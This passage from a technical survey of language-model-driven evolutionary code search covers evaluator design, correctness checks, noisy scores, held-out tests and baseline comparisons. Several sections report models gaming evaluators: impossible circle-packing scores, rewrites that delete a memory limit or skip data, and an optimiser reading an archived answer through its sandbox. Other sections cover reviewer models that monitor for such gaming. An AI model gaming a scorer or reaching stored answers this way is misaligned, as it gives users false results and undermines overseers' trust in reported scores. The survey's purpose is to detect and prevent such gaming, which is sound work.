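| GPT-5.2-Codex (stronger) | No | 338 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (weaker) | Yes | 87 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (weaker) | No | 101 | 0% |

The reviewer was the weaker of the two models in every setting, and it may have missed some cases or flagged legitimate programs. However, the runs without a reviewer show the same pattern. In those runs, the stronger model's highest scores were above $10^{10}$. Non-overlapping circles in the unit square have a total area of at most 1, which limits the sum of 26 radii to $\sqrt{26/\pi}\approx2.88$, so these scores must be false. The weaker model's highest score was 2.63598, which is plausible.

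Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models game the evaluator more. That may be right, but they compared only two models on one task, and their results for OpenEvolve suggest that access to the evaluator may also explain the gaming. OpenEvolve used the stronger of the two models and wrote about 1,500 programs per run, but its highest score was only 2.541 and it produced no impossible scores. In OpenEvolve, the model answers a single prompt and can't explore files, while in Vesper it can read the source code, run the evaluator and try again. If the two systems used equivalent evaluators, this access seems to matter at least as much as the model's ability.

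The gaming did surprisingly little harm to the search. After the researchers excluded every score above 3, the best packing from the stronger model's runs without a reviewer scored 2.63599, as good as the best from its runs with a reviewer. This was probably because the false scores were implausibly high and so easy to exclude. A false score of 2.64 would have passed the same filter and looked like a new record.

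The weaker model's reviewed runs contained no gaming, but they produced only about 376 programs in total, too few to rule out a low rate. If the true rate were 0.8%, a sample of that size would still contain no cases about 5% of the time. At that rate, a search with 10,000 programs would produce about 80 that gamed the score.

None of these experiments compares language models with random edits on the same flawed evaluator, which would be the direct test. The two methods also produce very different numbers of programs. A PushGP run of the kind that Hernandez and colleagues used can produce 1.2 million programs, so if one random program in 2,000 exploits a flaw, about 600 programs in the run would do so. In Vesper, the stronger model without the database produced only 338 programs per run, of which about 26 were flagged. A language model with access to the evaluator can therefore be far more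 likely to game the metric with any one program, while a long run of genetic programming still produces more such programs in total.

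## Building an evaluator and checking the winner

Most of these exploits used a gap that the user could have closed before the search began. The work goes roughly in this order.

1. Write down what counts as a correct result.
2. Make correctness a condition for getting a score.
3. Run the evaluator on programs that are known to be good or bad.
4. Isolate the evaluator from the code it scores.
5. Run cheap tests before costly ones.
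6. Keep some tests back from the search.
7. Score the winner again and read its code.

### Writing the specification

The specification lists a program's inputs, its required output, the conditions the output must meet and the quantity the search should improve. It should include the conditions a human programmer would take for granted.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on ten problems from computer systems research. One task was to spread the components of a language model, called experts, over several graphics chips so that each chip had about the same amount of work. One program balanced the load very well by giving 97% of the experts no weight. The researchers then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy.

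The meaning of a high score also depends on details that are easy to forget. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* lists the test set, the information each program receives, the penalties and tie-breaks, and the stopping rule. These are worth recording with the specification because changing any of them changes the target of the search.

### Correctness as a condition

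Some evaluators subtract a penalty for errors, so a program can sometimes raise its score by making its answer less correct. Suppose the evaluator for the 26 circles subtracts 0.2 for every unit by which circles overlap or cross a wall. Increasing the radius of each of the 25 circles in the five-by-five grid by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises the sum of the radii by $25\varepsilon$. Forty pairs of neighbours now overlap by $2\varepsilon$ each, and circles cross the walls in 20 places by $\varepsilon$ each, for a total violation of $100\varepsilon$. The penalty is only $20\varepsilon$, so the score rises by $5\varepsilon$. A penalty above 0.25 per unit would prevent this gain, but users can't usually calculate a safe value in advance.

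It is safer to solve

$$\max_p F(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(p)=1 ,$$

where $V(p)$ is 1 if program $p$ passes every correctness check and 0 otherwise.

Cheng and colleagues advise against giving every failed program a score of zero, because some contain good ideas. In one of their searches, a program hit a 600-second time limit, and a repaired version that took 2.6 seconds became the best of the run. For circle packing, the evaluator could score a valid packing by the sum of its radii and an invalid one by the negative of its total violation. Every valid packing then ranks above every invalid one, and invalid packings with smaller violations rank above those with larger ones.

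The check should also take place during the search, because a search that ignores a condition is unlikely to produce programs that meet it. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) evolved controllers for spacecraft, each paired with a certificate, a set of numbers from which a short calculation can prove that the controller meets a requirement. In one docking experiment, the search reserved half the places among its retained candidates for certified ones. Every run produced new certified designs, but none did when the researchers removed this rule and changed nothing else. Looking for certificates afterwards worked for only 2 of 9,399 controllers. The others may still have been safe, because the researchers looked for only one form of certificate.

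### Repairing the leaky grid

A correctness check can miss errors on inputs it doesn't cover. The evaluator that tested a function at 101 points missed everything between them, and a finer grid had the same weakness. Limiting the function's slope solves this by bounding how much the function can change between tested points.

Suppose the slope of $f$ is never steeper than $L$ in either direction, and the test points are a distance $h$ apart. Every $x$ is then within $h/2$ of some test point $x_k$, so

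$$f(x)\ \ge\ f(x_k)-\frac{Lh}{2} .$$

If $f$ is at least $Lh/2$ at every test point, it can't be negative anywhere. With $L=10$ and $h=0.01$, the margin is 0.05.

The function $-\sin^2(100\pi x)$ now fails, because it is 0 at the test points. But $0.05-\sin^2(100\pi x)$ equals exactly 0.05 at each of them and still falls to −0.95 in between. Its slope reaches about 314, so the repair works only if the evaluator also enforces the slope limit. Measuring the slope at sample points would leave the same kind of gap. One solution is to let programs output only the coefficients of a formula with a known limit. For example, the slope of

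$$f(x)=a_0+\sum_k a_k\cos(2\pi kx)$$

is never steeper than $2\pi\sum_k k\,|a_k|$, which the evaluator can calculate from the coefficients.

The margin also rejects some valid functions, including any that touch zero at a test point. The loss is small, because any valid function that respects the slope limit will pass if we add 0.05 to it, which raises its average by only 0.05. A grid ten times finer reduces this to 0.005. The evaluator needs fewer tests where the function is high. If $f(x_k)=0.5$ and $L=10$, the function can't reach zero within 0.05 of $x_k$, so no other test is needed there.

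### Exact arithmetic, interval bounds and formal proof

Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds almost every result, so a condition that seems to hold by a tiny margin may be false. The following checks give stronger guarantees, though some take more work than others.

| Check | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic at test points | The condition holds at those points, apart from rounding error | Very little |
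| Test points and a slope limit | The condition holds everywhere in the range | A slightly worse score and a proven slope limit |
| Exact arithmetic | Each tested inequality is exactly true | The output must consist of fractions, and long ones are slow to process |
| Interval bounds | The condition holds throughout a range | Many small calculations, sometimes with no verdict |
| Formal proof | A general statement is true, even for infinitely many cases | Someone or something has to write the statement and its proof |

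Exact arithmetic works well for checking a finite object such as a circle packing, and can be fast enough to use on every candidate. Jain and colleagues used it throughout the search on two of their three problems, and each check took milliseconds.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and always rounds outwards. For example, the lowest value of $f(x)=x^2-x+0.3$ between 0 and 1 is 0.05. Over the whole range, $x^2$ and $x$ each lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives only the bounds −0.7 and 1.3 for $f$. If the evaluator splits the range into 25 equal pieces, it gets a lower bound of at least 0.01 on each, which proves that $f$ is positive. The method can also handle logarithms and square roots, whose values usually aren't fractions.

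Erring on the safe side also helps with quantities that are hard to calculate. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best upper bound on the exponent $\omega$, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size. Any valid solution to a certain optimisation problem proves such a bound. Their version of the problem has about 7 million adjustable numbers. The problem contains one kind of quantity with no exact formula, so they replaced it with an upper limit, which could make the final bound weaker but never false. They lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177, so even a small error in the unsafe direction could have made the result worthless.

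A formal proof is written in a language that a small, trusted program can check line by line. Georgiev and colleagues obtained one in Lean, a widely used proof language, for AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya construction. One Google system derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and another system translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard to translate, and there was no exact formula to compare with actual sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

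A proof checker can't verify that the theorem is the one the user wanted. Jain and colleagues had Lean proofs for their best controllers in a pursuit task, but the controllers' ranking changed when the researchers replaced one standard approximation of the motion with another. The proofs were correct for the stated model, but engineers still had to judge whether that model was good enough.

### Testing the evaluator

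A small set of deliberately good and bad outputs can find many faults in minutes. For the circles, it might include these.

| Output | Right verdict | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid with a small extra circle | Valid, 2.5414 | Checks that are too strict |
| The same packing with the extra circle's radius raised to 0.05 | Invalid | Too large a tolerance for overlap |
| 27 non-overlapping circles | Invalid | No check on the number of circles |
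| The same circle 26 times | Invalid | An overlap test that skips identical circles |
| A radius with the special value "not a number" | Invalid | Comparisons that fail silently |
| An empty list | Invalid | Checks that pass because there is nothing to check |

The "not a number" case is easy to miss. In most programming languages, checking whether this value is larger than another returns "false", so an evaluator that rejects a packing when an overlap is larger than the tolerance will accept a packing whose overlap is "not a number".

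An evaluator written by a language model needs these tests just as much. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a system in which models write tasks and scoring code for agents that operate a computer. In early versions, one check set `chart_verified` to true and then awarded points because it was true. Another gave credit if a spreadsheet file existed, regardless of its contents. A program that does nothing would have exposed the first fault, and a program that creates an empty file would have exposed the second. The finished system scans the scoring code for such patterns and has the model rewrite any check that contains one.

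*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) notes that earlier defences were manual and specific to one task, and automates them with a loop in which one part attacks the evaluator and another repairs it. After every repair, the user should rerun the whole collection of examples, including the good ones, because an evaluator that rejects everything is useless even though it has no loopholes.

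### Isolating the evaluator

The program should return an answer, and the evaluator should calculate the score. For the circles, the program returns 26 triples of numbers and has no other way to affect the result.

Limiting what the model can edit is a good first step against gaming. Cheng and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent and harder to notice when the model could rewrite a whole file. In a task about placing models on graphics chips, one rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In a task about copying data between cloud providers, another rewrite cut the apparent cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. Search-and-replace edits inside marked blocks would have left the surrounding code unchanged. The researchers recommend starting with such edits and allowing full rewrites only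 when the search needs more variety.

Code inside a marked block can still open files or change shared variables when it runs. The evaluator should run each candidate in a separate process, with no access to the scoring code, stored answers or the internet, and should measure time and memory from outside that process. A coding agent that writes candidates needs the same restrictions. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, an optimiser read an archived answer because its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, gave it access.

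### Cheap tests first

Staged testing, as in AlphaEvolve, runs the slow full test only on programs that have passed an easier one. Cheng and colleagues suggest a longer sequence of tests for computer systems, from a rough cost formula through increasingly detailed simulators to the real system.

An evaluator should often run correctness checks first because they take little compute. Jain and colleagues first discarded unstable controllers using ordinary arithmetic, then ran the exact check, and saved Lean proofs mainly for the best designs.

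Sending a few rejected programs to the full test anyway shows how often the quick tests reject a good one.

### When the best score is mostly luck

Some evaluators score the same program differently each time, for instance because they simulate random traffic or measure running time on a busy computer. This is a separate fault from gaming, because scores can vary even when the program isn't exploiting a loophole.

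Suppose 50 candidates are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 50 such errors is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above zero, so the best candidate appears

$$2.25\times5\approx11$$

points better than it is. If the evaluator averages $n$ scores for each candidate, the figure falls to about $11/\sqrt n$, which is slow progress for the cost.

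Scoring in stages is more efficient. The user can score all 50 candidates once, then score the top ten another 15 times each and choose among them using only the new scores. The next table assumes that one evaluation takes 10 minutes.

| Plan | Evaluations | Computing time | How much better the winner appears than it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score all 50 once | 50 | 8 hours | 11.2 points |
| Score all 50 four times | 200 | 33 hours | 5.6 points |
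| Score all 50 sixteen times | 800 | 133 hours | 2.8 points |
| Score all 50 once, then the top ten 15 more times | 200 | 33 hours | 2.0 points |

Scoring the winner another 25 times would take about four hours and give an estimate with no selection effect and a standard error of 1 point. The user should report this estimate and leave out the scores used to select the program.

The first stage can also eliminate the best candidate. If one candidate is truly 5 points better than the other 49, a single score places it in the top ten only about 55% of the time. If it is 10 points better, this rises to about 87%. When the expected differences are small, the first stage should keep more candidates or score each one more than once.

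Noise also affects the search. In a simulated network task with random starting times, Cheng and colleagues found that GEPA rejected 89–97% of its proposals. GEPA requires a new program to beat its parent on a small sample of tests, so noisy scores can lead it to reject good proposals. Cheng and colleagues recommend using the median of several scores. The median is less precise than the average when errors follow a bell curve, but one very slow run hardly affects it.

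Fixing the random numbers makes scores repeatable, but the search can then favour programs that happen to suit those numbers. The user also no longer sees the variation in scores that would reveal this. The final scores should always use new random numbers.

### Tests that the search never uses

A program can also overfit the test cases even when the scores are free of noise. In a scheduling task, Cheng and colleagues found that programs scored on a single pattern of computer availability did worse on unseen patterns, and that a more varied test set reduced this overfitting.

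The amount of feedback can have a similar effect. On the same task, the search cut costs by 7.7% when the model received only the total cost, 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases, and 10.2% when it received a full breakdown of every case. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting. That seems plausible, but the differences are small enough that they may partly be due to chance.

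The remedy is to keep some cases out of the search and use them once, on the final program. If the user looks at the results, changes the prompt and runs the search again, those cases have influenced the search. Using them to choose among 50 finalists also reintroduces the selection effect from the noise example.

The *EPOCH* system (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) builds this step into the search. A candidate has to pass correctness checks and a challenge to the reason it is supposed to work. Each check returns "yes", "no" or "unresolved", and only "yes" lets the candidate through. The system then freezes the final program and runs it in fresh processes on 32 test inputs that the search has not used.

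On 12 programming tasks, EPOCH averaged 0.65 during development and AdaEvolve averaged 0.53. On inputs not used during development, EPOCH's lead shrank from 0.12 to 0.04, and on one task EPOCH scored 0.27 lower than AdaEvolve. Overfitting may not explain the whole change, because the second comparison covered only seven tasks, but the change is still a good reason to report scores on unused inputs as well as development scores.

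A problem such as the 26 circles has only one case, so none can be held out for testing. A second evaluator, written from the specification independently of the first and using exact arithmetic, can replace unseen tests.

### Reading the winner

Passing the final tests doesn't show how the program works, so the user should also read its code. Warning signs include constants that match the test inputs, special treatment of particular cases, access to files or the clock, and code that catches errors and continues. Removing a suspicious part and scoring the program again shows how much of the score depends on it.

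Evolved programs are often short enough to read. Across the ten systems problems, OpenEvolve's programs averaged 262 lines and ShinkaEvolve's averaged 458. Cheng and colleagues report that they readily understood the solutions in all their case studies. Pictures can also help. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* credits AlphaEvolve's built-in displays with making it feasible to detect false perfect scores.

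A person also has to decide how far a mathematical construction generalises beyond the cases tested. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) emphasises that AlphaEvolve did not prove theorems in its experiments, and that mathematicians still had to turn patterns from a finite set of tests into general statements.

If the winner is invalid, the user should add it to the collection of known bad programs, repair the evaluator and score the whole population again. Deleting only the winner would leave its relatives in the database, and they may contain the same exploit.

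### A second model as reviewer

Reading only the winning program doesn't stop an exploit from spreading during the search. In Vesper, by Ishibashi and colleagues, a second coding agent therefore inspects every candidate after scoring. The agent decides whether the program addresses the problem or exploits the evaluator, and Vesper never uses a flagged program as a parent.

The table in Ishibashi and colleagues' paper doesn't support their claim that reviewing improved the stronger model's results. Without the database of earlier attempts, the best packing was equally good with and without the reviewer, once they excluded the impossible scores. With the database, the best packing scored 2.63110 with the reviewer and 2.63599 without. Every setting had the same budget of 40 million tokens, and the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs when the reviewer was on. With two runs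 per setting, these results can't show whether the reviewer helps the search, but a simple upper limit on the score did just as well here and took almost no computation.

Nobody reports how many flagged programs were really exploits. If the reviewer catches 90% of exploits but also flags 5% of honest programs, then in the setting with 338 programs and 26 flags per run, about 16 of those flags would be false alarms and about one real exploit would be missed. False alarms may also fall mainly on unusual programs, which are the most valuable ones in a search for new ideas. A user can estimate both error rates by reading a random sample of flagged programs and another of unflagged ones.

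A reviewer is most useful where no simple limit exists and a false score looks plausible. It should come after the executable checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, ranks learned verifiers below such checks because a learned verifier is itself a model and can be gamed. This problem gets worse over a long search, since programs that the reviewer wrongly accepts can be selected as parents.

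### Evolving a cheaper evaluator

All these steps assume that running the real test many times is practical. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Janus* that checking one of AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication methods takes 0.7 milliseconds, while a large network simulation takes 11 to 27 hours and an early result from a physical battery takes about four days.

A common approach is to use a proxy, a fast program that predicts the real score. But a search can exploit a fixed proxy as it exploits any other evaluator. Liu and colleagues show this with a fluorescent protein, using a proxy trained on sequences close to the natural one. As the search moved away from those sequences, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

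Janus evolves the proxies alongside the programs. A language model writes several proxies from a description of the problem, and the system adjusts their constants to fit the real results so far. The proxies rank new candidates, and at intervals the system sends a promising one to the real evaluator, with some preference for candidates whose scores are uncertain or whose code is unusual. Only a program with a valid real result can enter the population. Each real result changes how much the system relies on the proxies that ranked the program highly. The model regularly writes new proxies, and Janus keeps those that best pick out the top programs, even if their predictions for poor programs are inaccurate.

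The researchers compared Janus with the same search without proxies on five simulated design tasks, with three runs of each. They counted the real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the search without proxies finally achieved.

| Task | Without proxies | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Network queue management | 222 | 100 |
| Device that separates light by wavelength | 48 | 40 |
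| Chemical reactor control | 15 | 3 |
| Delivery of perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59.1%. If each network evaluation took 11 hours, as in a large simulation, Janus would save about 56 days of computing on that task. Evolving the proxies seems to help. With only the original proxies, the final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network task and from 656% to 430% on the light-separating device.

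These figures count only real evaluations. They leave out the compute used to write and fit proxies, which matters more when the real evaluator needs fairly little compute. The proxies may also keep ranking a good but unfamiliar program too low, so Janus occasionally sends a new program to the real evaluator without ranking it first. Janus doesn't protect against a loophole in the real evaluator, because that evaluator still determines which programs survive.

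*MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) evolves an evaluator before the main search and then freezes it. The programs control robots in long tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the final outcome gives little information about which step went wrong. A language model writes several evaluators, which all score the same recordings of the starting program. The system then develops the evaluator that wins a majority vote among several independent judgements by a language model. The search solved neither of the two kinds of task when it used evaluators that had not been evolved.

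Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of five judges is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they are copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes, the majority can be wrong almost as often as a single judge. The frozen evaluator was also chosen using only the starting program's behaviour, so it may be unreliable for the very different programs that appear later. To guard against a misleading final score, MEMENTO records how often each program actually completes the task and keeps that figure out of the search, so the user can compare it with the score.

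## Testing whether the evolutionary machinery helps

With a good evaluator, a user can skip evolution and ask a strong model for 2,000 separate programs, score them all and keep the best. Populations, islands and selection rules add code, settings and waiting time, so they ought to find better programs for the same money.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, point out that developers of new systems typically skip this comparison. They ran it in four areas and concluded that most of the machinery is probably redundant. They mainly tested ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI built. Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there, so they had no obvious reason to make the system look bad.

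### Two simple baselines

One baseline is independent sampling. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, adds a minimal way of building on earlier programs.

```
repeat 6 times:
    programs = 20 independent samples
    repeat 9 times:
        programs = 20 new samples, each from a prompt that includes
                   3 random working programs from the last generation
return the best program seen
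```

The prompt also gives the scores of the three programs. A program that fails to run can't appear in a later prompt, but the programs are otherwise chosen at random, so a poor one is as likely to become a parent as a good one. This is still a simple form of evolutionary search, as Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing it with ShinkaEvolve therefore tests whether selection by score, islands and the other additions help, but not whether building on earlier programs does.

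### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

The nine problems come from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Each method could spend $20 per problem on Gemini 2.5 models, enough for 500 to 800 programs with ShinkaEvolve. All the prompts gave very little advice on how to solve the problem. AlphaEvolve's published results are in the table for reference, but its budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

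| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
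| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio for 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential conditioned sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. Between equally good methods, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 on the seven untied problems would happen by chance about 45% of the time, so these counts can't show that either baseline is better or worse than ShinkaEvolve.

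Some of the wins also mean little. In the sphere problem, 438 is better than 402, but none of the three methods came close, on a $20 budget, to the 592 spheres in the best arrangement known before AlphaEvolve.

The biggest weakness is that the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. In a separate test with a similar prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best circle packing in only one of three runs. Another run for the table could easily have scored below 2.63598, and sequential conditioned sampling might then have won that problem too. Bad luck could equally explain one of ShinkaEvolve's losses.

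Independent samples don't affect one another, so one large batch can show what smaller budgets would have achieved. If $c$ out of $n$ programs match a target score, the chance that a random $k$ of them include at least one match is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} .$$

For example, if 2 of 2,000 programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them about 75% of the time. Gideoni and colleagues used this formula, and a similar calculation for sequential conditioned sampling, to argue that both baselines do well at every budget up to $20. But the target in these calculations is the score from a single ShinkaEvolve run, so the confidence intervals don't account for how much that score would vary between runs.

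The baselines can run many programs at once, so they took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

The researchers adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's options in its favour because it was not competitive with its default settings. They did not run AlphaEvolve, whose code is private. OpenEvolve kept crashing with Gemini models, so they ran it with OpenAI models and got results on six problems. It did worse on average than the other three methods, and its circle packing scored 2.541, the same score it got stuck at in the AdaEvolve tests.

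### Hints and formulations

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing gives the best known score, suggests placing circles in the corners and along the edges, and recommends particular optimisers. ShinkaEvolve reached the best packing in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt. With so few runs, a result this favourable to the hints would occur one time in five even if they made no difference.

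The same hints lowered the scores of both baselines, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.63590 to 2.621 for sequential conditioned sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes they had seen it make, and other methods may make different ones. A fair comparison requires giving every method the same prompt, but that may not be enough if the prompt was tuned for one of them.

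Changing the formulation had a much more consistent effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves. Neither can be negative far from zero, and the aim is to make the region where they may be negative as small as possible. AlphaEvolve searched functions of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{n=0}^{3}\alpha_n H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right)e^{-\pi x^2},$$

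where the $H_{4n}$ are fixed polynomials and the search chooses the numbers $\alpha_n$. The researchers extended the sum to $n=7$ and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then all improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482 for the same $20. AlphaEvolve's improvement on the earlier human result had been from 0.3523 to 0.3521, about a twentieth as large.

The new formulation includes every function in the old one, because the extra numbers can be zero, so its best possible result can't be worse. However, the old formulation left only three numbers to choose, and almost any program that calls a standard optimiser can find their best values. The methods all tied at 0.3521 because they had reached the limit of a small problem, so the tie is little evidence of which would do best on a large one.

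Gideoni and colleagues also made three other problems harder by restricting the allowed answers, and the methods again finished close together. One of these results looks wrong. They report that all three methods reached 2.514 when no circle could have a radius above 0.1. But the five-by-five grid with a small extra circle stays within that limit and scores 2.541. Either 2.514 is a misprint, or all three methods failed to find an easy packing.

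### Competitions and noisy scaffolds

The same researchers tested the baselines on ten competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build machine-learning models, and compared them with AIDE, a system designed for this kind of task. Each method had 24 hours per competition. Programs for these competitions almost never run at the first attempt, so the researchers gave both baselines an extra step in which the model uses the error messages to repair its code. Sequential conditioned sampling beat AIDE on six of the ten competitions, but independent sampling beat it on only two.

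Each method wrote 50 programs for each of the ten problems in ALE-Bench Lite, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may lose time by editing parts of files instead of rewriting them, or that it may keep pursuing poor approaches because each program builds on earlier ones. Fifty programs is also a small number for a system that needs time to build up a useful population.

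These scores come from the contests' public tests, which can be misleading. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) used private tests to rescore the best programs from runs of four evolutionary systems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score had risen during the search, but its private score fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 on the same problem. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems.

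The last area was the design of agent scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that calls a language model several times to answer one question, for example by asking five times and returning the most common answer. The methods searched for scaffolds on the 30 questions of a 2024 school mathematics competition, with three attempts at each question. The researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every search method, including independent sampling. It fell by about 5% for simple majority voting, which scored higher than all of them on the new questions.

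Part of that fall is the usual result of choosing the highest of many noisy scores. When the researchers evaluated the winning scaffolds ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling in a given run. Independent sampling produced a better scaffold when the researchers retested the most promising ones before choosing, and this more careful evaluation helped more than a more elaborate search did.

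### Evidence that building on earlier programs helps

The AlphaEvolve white paper reports an ablation study, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see how much worse it gets. In the "no evolution" version, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, so it never saw its own improvements. With the same amount of computing, this version did clearly worse than the full system at both finding faster ways to multiply matrices and fitting spheres around a central one. The paper plots each version's results as an average over several targets, with three runs per target.

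Removing the background information from the prompt also worsened results on both tasks. Using only a small model, evolving one function instead of the whole file, and keeping the prompts fixed each worsened results on matrix multiplication. The study is good evidence for building on earlier programs, but it doesn't include a version that picks parents at random or one that keeps revising its single best program, so it can't show how much AlphaEvolve gains from its islands or its archive.

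In *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a simple hill climber on four problems, including bin packing and finding short routes between cities. The hill climber shows the model the best program so far and replaces that program whenever a new one scores higher. With GPT-3.5, it did better with 500 requests than independent sampling did with up to 100,000.

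The hill climber was also competitive with FunSearch, Evolution of Heuristics and ReEvo on every problem except a version of bin packing. Evolution of Heuristics was consistently the best on the routing problem. So even in 2024, feedback from earlier programs seemed to matter a lot, while an elaborate population seemed to matter only sometimes.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are so old. The study may also overstate the gap, because it compares the hill climber with the top fraction of the independent samples, while a user would keep only the best one.

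The best recent evidence that evolutionary search helps comes from mobile networks. A base station must divide its radio capacity among several services as their signal quality changes. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) searched for short Python programs to control this division. They ran each method ten times, with 64 programs per run generated by the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

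Independent sampling generated all 64 programs from the task description. Evolution generated 16 that way, then made 48 revisions of programs picked at random from the current best four. Each revision prompt included the parent's score and a summary of its behavior. The table shows average scores on 200 simulations not used in the search. A reference method that is always given the current signal quality scores 1.052.

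| Method | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 | 0.192 |
| Evolution from a simple fixed rule | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| Evolution from an expert's rule | 0.677 | 0.045 |
| The expert's rule without evolution | 0.613 | – |

Independent sampling improved little after the first few programs, while evolution kept improving until the budget ran out. The difference between 0.158 and 0.327 is fairly convincing. With ten runs of each method, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time.

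But the starting program made an even larger difference. Starting from the simple fixed rule raised the result from 0.327 to 0.529, even though the rule itself scores slightly below zero on the unseen simulations. Its code contained the formula relating signal quality to data rate, which the task description left out. That formula may well explain most of the gain.

The independent samples also received no feedback, so the study can't rule out that a hill climber given the same feedback as the population would have done just as well.

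The evolutionary search also missed an easy improvement. The researchers read one evolved program and found that it overestimated the data rate about fivefold when the signal was strong. When they corrected a single number in the program, its score on the simulations used in the search rose from 0.323 to 0.726. The best average score of any evolutionary method on those simulations was 0.681.

### Whether the choice of parents matters

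Sequential conditioned sampling picks its parents at random and still does well, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, where putting random earlier programs in the prompt made results worse. The two experiments used different tasks and models. Sequential conditioned sampling also picks only from programs in the latest generation that ran, and it starts again after ten generations, so a bad line of programs can't last long. Nobody seems to have tested both ways of choosing parents in the same system on the nine mathematical problems, though that experiment would cost little to run.

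Assumpção and colleagues found that CodeEvolve's results depend more on its parts working together than on any single operator. If that is true of other systems, removing one part at a time may give a poor estimate of what each contributes.

Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve, each with 100 iterations, and traced every winning program back through its parents to the starting program. The typical chain had only six steps on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most of the other iterations went to branches that contributed nothing to the winner. That isn't necessarily wasteful, since independent sampling also discards every program but one.

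Sequential conditioned sampling may keep up because such short chains fit within ten generations. The 15-mutation chain behind AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program would have been too long.

Pelleriti and colleagues also found that about 30% of the lines added during a search were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The most common edit was adjusting constants, although changes to a program's structure or speed were more likely to raise its score. Because language models are an expensive way to adjust constants, the researchers propose a further baseline, in which a model lists the adjustable numbers in one program from the middle of a run and a standard optimiser tunes them in 24 evaluations. If the tuned program scores close to the run's final score, the second half of the search was mostly tuning.

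### Coding agents instead of a population

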